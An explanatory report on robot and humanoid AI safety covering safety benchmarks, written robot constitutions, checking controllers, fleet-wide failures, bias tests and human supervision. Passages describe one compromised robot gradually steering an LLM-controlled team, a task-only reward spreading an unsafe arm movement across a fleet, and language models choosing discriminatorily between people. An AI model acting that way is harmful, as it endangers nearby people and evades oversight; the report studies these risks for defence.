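Google DeepMind has built the longest series of safety tests for robot models. Sermanet and colleagues released the first version, ASIMOV, in March 2025. They based its questions on hospital injury reports and on everyday photographs that an AI model had altered to add a hazard. They then asked models whether a given instruction was undesirable. A model's score is the share of its answers that match those of human raters. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 90 per cent on the questions based on injury reports.

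*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and the physical limits of a particular robot.

| Material | Question | Result, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| The same scenarios | How would this action change the risk? | 74% correct for the best models |
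| 287 generated videos | When was the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury? | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average |
| 164 images, each with a stated limit | Which objects can this robot handle safely? | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The strongest result is on written descriptions, but a robot has to recognise danger through its cameras. The accuracy gap between text and video was 40 per cent for GPT-5 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. A robot that steps in 0.75 seconds late may also be unable to help, because a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in that time. The smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally did even worse.

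The poor results on physical limits look easier to fix. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 examples that required it to list every object in the picture and check each against the limit before answering. After this training, it broke the limits less often than any of the leading models.

Google DeepMind also builds safety reasoning into its own robot models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons explicitly about safety violations as one of several layers of protection. In its July 2026 successor, a planning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 passes instructions to a separate model for movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a third test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain.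 *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planner did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The planner halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

Google does not treat the model's judgment as a substitute for ordinary safety equipment. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A high benchmark rank falls far short of demonstrating the reliability that the industrial standard requires of a system that stops a robot.

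A robot may also need to do more than refuse a task. If a pan catches fire while the robot is cooking, for example, refusing to continue won't put out the fire. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that accept-or-refuse tests are too narrow, and also scores the robot's choice between recovering alone and handing over to a person.

### Writing the rules down

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of the AI model's prompt. People can write one by hand, but Sermanet and colleagues generate theirs from pictures. An AI model suggests a hazard to add to a photograph of an ordinary room, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The AI model then generates situations and instructions for the edited picture, some harmless and some not, and writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. One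 of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produces thousands of overlapping rules. To merge them, a program adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict with the others. In another step, the model invents a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to cover that case, and repeats the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

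When the robot receives an instruction, the model checks whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also name the rule that the instruction breaks and propose a safer action, which makes its answer easier for people to check.

Constitutions have a modest measured benefit in normal use. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human raters 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution, 85.1 per cent with Asimov's three laws and 87.7 per cent with the constitution that did best overall. The comparison slightly favours the constitutions, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The best constitution was about 300,000 characters long, which slows the model down and is far too much for most people to review. Long, specific constitutions help much more when someone has deliberately manipulated the model, but the risk of manipulation also makes it unwise to rely on the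 model's judgement alone.

The model still has to interpret its rules. In a live trial, it flagged cutting a banana as a problem because a rule in its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, and some people would also object to this. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the rules for each site, because a factory may want robots to freeze when anyone is near, but a hospital can't work that way.

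### A second layer that can refuse

Engineers can let a learned model propose each action and have a simpler controller check it before the motors move. The controller compares the action with fixed limits, then allows, reduces or rejects it. Leet and colleagues used such a check to keep commands within their robot's operating limits. They cite an earlier evaluation in which a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra damaged its hardware.

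Suppose that, in the earlier distance example, the model commands the arm to move at 1.0 metre a second while a person is one metre away. The controller calculates that the highest safe speed is about 0.6 metres a second and slows the arm, whatever reasoning led to the command. Engineers can verify a controller like this because it has few inputs and its limits are numbers, but they can't check the model's response to every sentence that someone might say to a robot.

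But the controller can check only what it can measure, such as distance, speed, force and position. If the robot offers a hot pan to a child at 0.2 metres a second, every measurement may be within its limit. A temperature sensor could detect that the pan is hot, but the controller would also need to recognise the child and understand that the robot is offering the pan to the child. Consent is harder to check, because no sensor measures whether the woman agreed to give up her walking frame. Unfairness can be impossible to detect in a single action, because a robot that always serves one group of people last still makes only safe movements.

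Site rules can sometimes let a robot check where it is instead of judging what a situation means. For example, an operator can require the camera to switch off at the door of the shower room, and a simple controller can enforce that. The drawback is that the robot could not then see someone who had fallen in the shower.

Blocking an action can also leave a danger in place. For example, if the controller freezes a robot that has just lit the stove, the stove stays on. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that rule-based monitors stop obvious hazards by abandoning the task, and have trouble when a risk develops during an ordinary chore.

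Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a "safety brain", a protected second AI model that checks instructions against a constitution before they reach the robot's body. They tested the checking step but did not build the whole system. A second model may miss the same dangers as the first. In Leet and colleagues' test, six models from three companies almost never refused the toaster, burner or power-bank instructions. A model that only judges whether an action is harmful might do better, since asking about acceptability reduced errors in the 2023 study, but nobody could verify it as thoroughly as a speed limit.

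### One robot, several people

Most of these tests involve one robot and one instruction, with no real people present. In a group, the robot also has to decide whose instruction to follow. Suppose one worker tells it to move a trolley, and another, who is using the trolley to block off a wet floor, tells it to leave the trolley alone. Both instructions are clear, and either would be harmless by itself. Under one of the generated constitutions, the robot should follow instructions carefully and ask when they are unclear, but this doesn't settle which worker it should obey.

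Liu and colleagues argue that designers must consider whose authority a humanoid acts under, as well as whether it can act safely. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own system of robot governance, makes the related criticism that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. An operator could rank people by seniority, but then a manager's order might override the objection of the walking frame's owner. Letting anyone stop the robot but only certain people start a task is probably a better default, though it would also let one resident stop the robot from bringing another's medicine.

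The person giving the instruction may also be the one causing the harm. In the shower-room task, one person wants the photographs and other people are harmed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests that safety monitors should question users when an instruction leaves out safety details. Such questions help when the user has made an honest mistake, but here the user will confirm the request. The robot would have to refuse or ask the people in the shower room.

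Robots can also treat members of a group unequally. Azeem and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, by measuring how likely each was to produce particular sentence completions. In one task, a robot had to choose which of two people to ask for help with a heavy box. GPT-3.5 almost always selected the non-disabled person, whatever the other person's disability, although a deaf person can carry a box. It usually did the same for cooking dinner. In a task about which facial expression a robot should show, Mistral 7B selected disgust for Christians, Muslims and Jews.

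An average can hide this kind of treatment. When GPT-3.5 had to choose which hotel guest to help with luggage, it showed almost no overall preference between white guests and others. But it favoured white guests over guests described as "African-American", and guests described as "Black" over white guests.

Unequal treatment could also affect safety. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people in a manufacturing task. The task extends earlier research in which a robot's trust in a person can influence how much weight it gives that person's commands. A robot working alongside people might therefore give less weight to a blind worker's command to wait than to the same command from a colleague.

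The researchers included personal characteristics in the prompts even when these were irrelevant and forced the models to choose, so the results show what could happen if designers allowed such choices. Mistral 7B also picked people from less powerful groups for most tasks, so the bias did not always run in the same direction. Both models are old, and the newer tests above do not repeat these comparisons.

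A simple safety controller also has this problem, because it relies on software that detects people. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin.

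## What new dangers arise when robots are connected to each other?

All the robots in a building may use the same software to detect people. If that software tends to miss children, then when one robot fails to detect a child, the next robot will probably fail too. Testing one robot at a time would not show how often several robots miss the same child.

Nguyen and colleagues describe three risks that a network adds. Information can become stale, meaning it no longer matches the world when a robot uses it. Failures can be correlated, so that several robots fail together because they depend on the same thing. Errors or malicious instructions can spread from one robot to others. Walking humanoids are especially exposed because they have to keep balancing when a connection fails.

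### Acting on old information

Suppose one robot reports that an aisle is clear, and another acts on that three seconds later. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second could have come 4.8 metres down the aisle by then, more than the 3.91 metres the legged robot in the earlier example needed. The second robot's own sensors may detect the person in time, but not if the person is behind a shelf, where a report from another robot would have been most useful.

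The plans that robots share can become outdated, just as their reported positions can. If a robot reserves an aisle for the next ten seconds and then stumbles, the other robots will still plan around a reservation it can't keep. Nguyen and colleagues want each shared item to include its source and how long it is valid, so that robots can discard it when it expires.

Late messages can also make a robot fall if its control depends on them. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wagner and Wietfeld connected up to 16 simulated humanoids through real mobile-network equipment. A device on such a network normally has to ask permission to send data and then wait for a slot. When the humanoids had to do this, some fell while walking over rough ground. The researchers then used software that predicted when the robots would need to send data and granted the slots in advance. This cut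 the sending delay by up to half and almost eliminated the falls.

It can be safer not to resend a lost message. Resending makes sense for a file, but a resent balance command may arrive after the robot's posture has changed.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) is a rare detailed record of a large connected fleet. It describes 96 two-armed mobile robots that learned to pack phones into boxes, with cloud servers calculating their movements. About 83 per cent of the operations that sent movements back to the robots took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the calculation. A person walks 32 to 40 centimetres in that time.

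A robot may also act on an outdated instruction after its control program restarts. If the program crashes while a server is working out the robot's next movement, the server's reply may arrive after the program has restarted and somebody has rearranged the table. The robot would make a movement planned for the old arrangement, and no error message would appear. The fleet's designers therefore gave each running copy of the control program its own identifier, which is included in every request and reply. A restarted program discards replies addressed to the copy it replaced.

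### Two robots carrying one load

As in the earlier aisle example, robots that carry a load together can upset each other's balance even without a network. Nguyen and colleagues report an analysis by Wu and co-workers of two HRP-2 humanoids, in which the follower started walking only after it felt the leader pull on the load. With the leader moving at 0.1 metres a second, the 54-kilogram follower had to take its next step within about 0.72 seconds to keep the pair stable. In simulation it began after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. Because a delay in one robot can make the other fall, a person could be hurt by a robot that was working properly.

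Robots carrying a load together can fall even when their steps are precisely timed. McGill and Lee had two small physical humanoids carry a stretcher while exchanging updates by radio 100 times a second. Their steps matched to within about 5 milliseconds, but the distance between them drifted, and they fell after 15.5 seconds on average. Hawley and Suleiman dealt with drift by giving two small Nao robots yielding arms and a planner that corrected their relative position with each step. The pair carried loads of up to half a robot's weight, but only at about 2 centimetres a second, which means more than eight minutes to cover a ten-metre aisle.

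*Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (Pandit, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no messages between the robots. Each robot receives a place to hold the object and a desired motion for the whole object. It uses these to work out the motion needed at its own end, then runs the same learned controller as the others, 50 times a second. The researchers trained the controller first on single robots and then on pairs, with boxes of at most 1.5 kilograms.

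In simulation, teams of every size up to ten robots used the controller to lift a test load in more than 97 per cent of trials, and the larger teams could manage loads of up to 50 kilograms. Training the controller on pairs of robots made a large difference with awkward objects. Four robots lifted a bed in 85 per cent of trials, but in only 44 per cent when the controller had been trained on a single robot.

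The results are impressive, but people would still need to keep clear. Teams of three dropped the load or lost their hold in 5.5 per cent of the eight-second trials, and teams of ten in 0.5 per cent. A ten-robot team doing 100 such carries a shift would average one failure every two shifts. The simulations also included no people. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a robot can't determine from force alone why its partner has stopped. If a worker steps in front of the rear robot, the front one may sense only a drag on the load.

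Pandit and colleagues also demonstrated the method on two physical Digit robots carrying a cardboard box. An external motion-capture system sent each robot the box's position. The robots did not need to communicate with each other, but both depended on that system. If it had frozen, both would have acted on the same outdated position.

### A hundred robots with one weakness

Suppose a site has 100 robots, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a dangerous error during a shift. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If they all come from one shared cause, such as a faulty software update, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 100 robots err together. A mixed case, in which a tenth of each robot's risk comes from a shared cause, is probably more realistic.

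| Source of the errors | Chance of at least one error in a shift | Chance that all 100 robots err | Average errors per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | Practically zero | 0.1 |
| One-tenth shared | 8.6% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Fully shared | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The average is the same in every row, but the accidents differ greatly. With three shifts a day, independent errors would cause an incident every three or four days, nearly always involving a single robot. Staff could get used to these, and engineers could learn from many cases. The fully shared cause would produce no errors for about a year on average, then 100 dangerous errors in one shift. A site with a perfect record for several months might therefore be in either situation.

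Correlated errors also make backups less effective. Suppose two robots watch the same crossing, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a person. If their errors are independent, both will miss the person one time in a million. If they run the same software and have trouble with the same people, they could both miss the person as often as one time in a thousand. In that case, an engineer who multiplied the two probabilities would underestimate the risk of both robots missing someone by a factor of a thousand.

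The phone-packing fleet shows that real faults do cluster. It had 30 faults on 22 robots during a working day of just under seven hours. Four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when a host computer ran out of memory, and they did not return that day. Counting faults that began within two minutes of each other as one event reduces the 30 faults to 19 events, which means eleven faults merged into others. A rough calculation suggests that about four would have merged by chance if the faults had been independent.

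Those robots worked at tables, so a stop mainly caused delay. The same memory fault would be much more dangerous if four walking robots relied on that computer for their balance.

Even a sensible routine can cause several robots to fail at the same time. If all the robots broadcast their updates to a shared map at once, the map also goes out of date for all of them at once, and several may then choose the same destination. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method that staggers the broadcasts without reducing their frequency.

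### How one robot's lesson reaches every robot

Robots in a fleet share experience because it is an effective way to train them. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single vision-language-action model with 16 two-armed robots. Four of the robots restocked groceries, and the rest packed shoes or made tea, cocktails or fruit juice. People stepped in when a robot needed correcting. The robots sent their recordings to a central computer, which adjusted the model to favour actions that led to success and sent the new version to every robot every 50 training steps. Together, the robots collected about 60 hours of experience in four hours.

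The final model averaged 95 per cent across the eight tasks. This average combines pass-or-fail scores on the grocery tasks with scores on the long tasks that gave partial credit for each step. On the long tasks, the average rose from 79 to 91 per cent after the fleet spent an afternoon learning.

The connection that delivers an improvement to 16 robots in minutes can also deliver a mistake. In Wang and colleagues' main algorithm, each new version goes from training to the robots without being tested. The reward also depends only on whether the robot completes the task (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). Suppose a robot learns to restock a shelf more reliably by swinging its arm through a space where a human coworker sometimes stands. If nobody is there during training, the movement earns full reward, and every robot in the fleet will soon make it.

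An update can do harm even if all the data are genuine and nobody is attacking the system. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots learned by imitating their own successes, especially those that resembled the moments before a failure. With 96 robots, this raised the success rate at packing phones from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. But when only eight robots contributed, the new model did worse than the one it started from on both phone packing and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have produced a wide enough range of successes. Every robot that received this model would have become worse at both tasks.

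Malicious content can spread through ordinary conversation between robots. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one compromised robot could gradually steer a team controlled by language models away from its assigned roles, and that this was hard to detect from any one robot's behaviour.

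A robot's mistaken conclusion about a person can also spread to other robots. If a worker lets one robot pass close by because she is in a hurry, the robot may record that she does not mind. Once the fleet shares that record, every robot may start passing close to her, including those carrying something hot. People can similarly generalize too far by extending their trust in one robot to the rest of the fleet.

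### Containing a fault

The most important protection is a local fallback, meaning that each robot can keep people safe without a network. Nguyen and colleagues include onboard balance, limits on contact force and controlled falling in this fallback. Researchers have tested some of these measures on physical humanoids. For example, a controller called GentleHumanoid let a Unitree G1 hug people and help them stand up, with adjustable force limits of 5 to 15 newtons.

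A fallback for late network messages is harder to design. In the split controller described earlier, from *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), the robot reuses the server's last result if the next one is late. This works while the same foot stays on the ground, because the server's results then change slowly. They change abruptly when the other foot lands, so the robot does all the calculations itself for a tenth of a second around each planned step.

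The method's weakness is that the robot has to know when its foot will land. If it steps on a dropped part, its foot makes contact early, and the method offers no special protection. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

Freshness checks reject messages that are too old or from a situation that has ended. The identity tags in the phone-packing fleet are a working example on physical robots. Those robots have head cameras and two arms, so they are humanoids by a loose definition, but they don't have to balance. Except for the radio link between the stretcher carriers, the methods Nguyen and colleagues describe for handling delays between walking humanoids have been tested only in simulation.

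The same fleet also benefited from keeping faults local. Only the affected robots stopped, and faults took up 1.3 per cent of total robot time. When the researchers replayed the day's records as if every fault had forced a ten-minute restart of the whole fleet, it completed only 74 per cent as many tasks as it actually had. In this case the measure helps both safety and productivity, so companies are more likely to adopt it.

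Staged updates limit how many robots receive a bad model, but they usually miss rare errors. Suppose an operator gives a new version to five of 100 robots for five shifts. If the update causes a dangerous error once in every ten robot-shifts, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one error will appear before the other 95 robots receive it. If it causes one error in 1,000 robot-shifts, the chance is only about 2.5 per cent.

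Rare errors take many trials to detect. The phone-packing researchers tested their models in 120 trials on two robots that had not taken part in training. Even with no dangerous errors in those trials, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.5 per cent, by the rule of three used earlier for injury rates. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error. At roughly four minutes per trial, two robots would need more than four days of continuous work. The full fleet of 96 could finish in about two hours, but every robot would then be running the unproven model, so people would have to stay behind barriers. Neither option is practical when a new version is released every 50 training steps.

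A filter can check updates for signs of tampering before they enter the shared model. FedREDefense, a method cited by Nguyen and colleagues, tests whether an update could plausibly have come from real local data. This may stop updates fabricated by an attacker, but it would not have caught the eight-robot model, which came from real experience. Nguyen and colleagues leave gradual release and the detection of harmful updates to future research, and they found no study of shared robot learning that examined how an unsafe update would spread.

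Traceable messages help investigators after something has gone wrong. In the phone-packing fleet, each movement request identifies the robot, the running copy of its program, and the attempt and step the request belongs to. The reply adds the version of the model that produced the movement, so an investigator could find out which other robots ran the same version. A complete record would also include who approved a change of plan and what that person knew at the time, because a supervisor watching many robots may approve a change without examining it closely.

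An independent stop system gives people another way to intervene. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership between Agility and FORT Robotics for the Digit 5. The partnership includes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. The article gives no test results.

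Designers of such a system have to decide what a robot should do if the stop signal's radio link fails. If the robot keeps working, nobody can be sure that the pendant will stop it. If it sits down, one radio failure could make the whole fleet sit down at once, perhaps blocking the aisles people need to get out. Sitting down still seems the better choice, as long as each robot can do it without the network and the site keeps its exits clear of robots. If a robot needs the network to sit down, losing the link could make it fall, as with Agility's earlier external safety controller.

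### Robots from different makers

Many sites will have robots from several companies, and those robots may not be able to exchange even basic information. Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026) reports the publication of ISO 21423:2026, which sets common communication requirements for industrial mobile robots from different suppliers in the same facility. A company that mixes brands now often has to pay for custom connections or rely on one supplier's fleet software. A common standard should make mixing brands cheaper, and could let a robot of one brand warn another about a blocked aisle.

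The announcement doesn't specify the protocol or the messages, and it mentions neither a certification scheme nor a timetable for manufacturers to adopt the standard. It is also unclear how the standard will fit with VDA 5050, a German standard already in use for driverless vehicles. Publishing the standard won't by itself ensure that any two robots can work together.

Humanoids may need to share more information than a general standard for mobile robots covers. For a cart, a position, a speed and a planned path are usually enough. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a humanoid also needs to send nearby robots information about where it will put its feet, what it is touching and how much space its moving body will take up, and that compact formats for this information barely exist.

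Robots that share a common language can still send each other false or outdated messages. Without separate checks on who sent a message and when, a compromised cart from one maker could report to every other maker's robots that an occupied aisle is empty.

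## How many robots can one person supervise?

A human supervisor might notice someone in an aisle reported as empty, but only if she is looking at that aisle. The number of robots she can supervise depends on how much she has to do for each one.

In remote operation, a person watches through cameras and moves the robot with hand controls, which takes all her attention and lets a stranger see into the room. With more autonomy, she picks a destination or an object and the robot works out the movements. With still more autonomy, the robot works alone and requests advice when it is unsure or approval before departing from its plan.

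Robotaxi companies use several of these forms. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's staff answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice. Some staff could also move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says they have done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

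Delay limits what a remote operator can do for a walking robot. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds to Markey's office, but Zhu's simulated humanoid could tolerate only 25 milliseconds while walking. A remote operator can therefore tell a humanoid where to go but can't keep it upright.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

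fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works for 9 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is ten. The supervisor spends a minute with each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its 9 minutes run out.

Real robots don't take turns so neatly. If each of the ten needs help a tenth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. Even that is optimistic for a lone supervisor, because it assumes that every robot gets help immediately. In practice the second robot has to wait, and a third may join it. A standard queueing model, in which the working and helping times vary at random around the same averages, gives these results:

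| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 10 minutes | 9.0 |

With ten robots, two or more are waiting or getting help about 65 per cent of the time. Adding ten more increases the number working by only 1.5 and makes the wait five times as long. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same plateau, where the person is overloaded and adding another robot no longer improves the result.

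It is also easy to underestimate interaction time, which makes the formula's result too high. Interaction time should include the time the operator takes to work out what the robot was doing and what went wrong. If that takes half a minute in the example, the fan-out drops from ten to seven. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, included this time for semi-autonomous vehicles in desert and woodland, and concluded that one operator could control two of them.

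Neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate the number of robots people actually handle, and that their error grows as the supervisor's estimate gets further from the robot's real ability. A supervisor who checks every 4 minutes on a robot that could manage alone for 9 minutes has time for only five robots.

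A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean a system is good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This raises fan-out, but the robot also gets less done.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

The best recent figures from a real fleet come from robotaxis, and no humanoid company appears to have published anything comparable. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis but have since loosened the rule.

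If Waymo's agents were always busy, the formula would imply that a car drives for 42 minutes for each minute of help. The agents presumably have some idle time, so the cars may need less help than that. But some cars are always parked or charging, so those on the road may need more. The companies could settle the question by disclosing how often their cars request help, but all seven refused to tell Markey's office.

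The ratio of robots to supervisors is also a poor guide to whether supervisors can keep up when many robots need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and that answers took longer than usual. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

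Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that some of these had ordinary causes, such as traffic. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The company knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand.

The queueing table assumes that robots need help independently, but a power cut can make many need it at once. If all ten robots in the example ask at the same time, the last waits 9 minutes. If 43 cars ask one agent at once and each question takes a minute, the last waits 42 minutes. Employing enough people to handle these surges would cancel much of the saving from autonomy, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of questions. Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges and can mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars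 ask less often. One decision can then replace hundreds of confirmations, though a mistake would affect every car in the area.

### Why a robot can't always wait

A humanoid waiting for a supervisor's answer, unlike a parked car, has to keep its balance, and it may be holding a heavy tote or blocking an aisle. If it is helping someone out of a chair, pausing for two minutes with the person halfway up is dangerous. A robot should therefore ask before it lifts the tote or the person, and it should always have a way to wait safely without the supervisor's help.

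Like the reports that robots share, a supervisor's answer can also go out of date, so the robot has to check it against what its sensors detect now. The robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But according to the office's report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

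### What the supervisor misses

In their 2017 review, *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, Wong and Seet conclude that the number of robots typically affects a supervisor's workload more than anything else. In one experiment they describe, people moved materials with one, two or four robots, and workload was significantly higher with four. In another, people inspected areas of a map with two, four or eight robots, and workload rose significantly with eight. These experiments don't establish a universal limit, because the tasks and the robots' abilities differed.

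Overloaded supervisors may settle for the first plan that looks workable, or drop some tasks, occasionally the most important ones. Poor awareness can cause problems even with a single robot. At a rescue-robot competition, one operator did not realise that the robot's camera was pointing off-centre, so the robot kept colliding with things and the team wasted more than half its time.

Giving robots more autonomy reduces the supervisor's work but creates a risk of complacency, in which people stop checking a system that rarely fails. Suppose a supervisor receives 200 requests a shift and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one about once a week, after roughly a thousand harmless ones that looked much the same. If she has begun to approve requests without looking, she no longer has meaningful human control, which many philosophers think a person must have to be blamed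 for what a robot does.

Researchers are trying to detect lapses of attention from eye movements. Ali, Robert and Tilbury (2025) simulated a reconnaissance mission with two ground robots. They used eye tracking and activity on a second task to classify people's awareness as high or low at points where a robot might need help, and were right 74 per cent of the time. Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026), in *HRI-SA*, point out that this might not carry over to real use, because the test could include data from people whose other data had trained the model, and because the analysis covered the moments just before a lapse rather than the lapse itself.

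Senaratne and colleagues ran a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 30 people, who supervised one robot in a tunnel and two in a cave. The robots sent pictures of possible signs of casualties, such as backpacks and helmets, for the person to check. The researchers counted the person as late if a picture had been waiting for at least 30 seconds. Their best model for detecting lateness combined eye movements with the list of waiting pictures. When tested on people who were not in its training data, it detected about 92 per cent of the late moments, but about 27 per cent of its alarms were false.

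A timer could have done this job better, since the software already records when each picture arrives. Eye tracking would be more valuable for problems that a robot has not reported, such as a wrong turn. Senaratne and colleagues recorded delays of that kind but have not yet tried to detect them. Their participants also complained that robot interfaces send alerts about problems the operator is already handling, which leads people to overlook the critical ones.

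### Sending help to the right robot

If several robots need help at once, software can decide which gets it first. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) give each robot a priority score and send each free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Their preferred method puts robots that have failed first, because they will do nothing until someone resets them. Uncertain robots come next. The software estimates uncertainty from how much several copies of the control model disagree. Robots at risk of failing come last. Each supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. The fleet learns from the supervisors' corrections.

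In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors that were also computer programs, the method achieved up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of supervision as the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues also tested it with two people supervising four real robot arms that pushed a cube to a target, and there it did only slightly better than the alternatives. They suggest that disagreement between the models is a less reliable sign that a robot needs help when the supervisors are real people, because the models may disagree over two equally good actions when the robot needs no help.

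The method also assumes that supervisors have perfect situation awareness and can switch between robots instantly. The workload studies suggest that neither is true. If switching takes half a minute, a supervisor may do better to stay with a robot that will soon need help again than to switch to one with a slightly higher score.

The order of priorities would also need to change around people. Hoque and colleagues wanted the fleet to complete tasks and learn, so they ranked robots that had failed above robots that were about to fail. On a shared floor, a robot about to drop a load beside a worker needs attention immediately, while one lying in an empty aisle can wait unless someone is under it.

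### Who else may stop a robot?

A remote supervisor will struggle to prevent a collision, even if she is watching the right robot. Over a link with Waymo's typical US delay, she sees the scene 0.15 seconds late and takes perhaps a second to react, and her command takes another 0.15 seconds to arrive. A robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 1.3 metres before it begins to stop.

The worker beside a robot will often see danger before the supervisor does, but has to know how to stop the robot, and Kenji Urada's colleagues did not. A customer in a shop knows even less about the robot and has no idea who supervises it. These gaps in knowledge are a strong reason to give everyone an obvious way to stop the robot without asking permission. Someone can die if there is no such control, whereas an unnecessary stop usually delays work by a few minutes.

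Some people will misuse a robot's stop button. If 1,000 customers pass a shop robot each day and one in 200 presses the button out of curiosity, the robot will stop five times. At four minutes per restart, it will lose 20 minutes a day, which a shop can probably tolerate. Children may cause many of these stops, but hiding the button from them would also hide it from everyone else.

The more serious objection is that a sudden stop can injure someone. A humanoid may fall when it loses power, a hand that freezes shut keeps hold of whatever it has gripped, including someone's fingers, and a robot that halts in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out.

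Everyone should therefore be able to trigger a controlled stop, in which the robot steadies itself, puts down its load if it can, and sits. If the controlled stop fails, cutting the power is better left to trained people. They would need to know which way the robot is likely to fall and move others out of the way first.

The position of the button matters too. The legged robot in the earlier example needs 3.91 metres to become safe, so a button on its chest is useless to anyone still at a safe distance. Wall buttons and portable pendants avoid this problem. Shouting "stop" or raising a hand would be more natural, but noise may drown out the shout and a shelf may hide the hand. A toddler can't be relied on to use any of these, so the robot has to detect the toddler and stop by itself.

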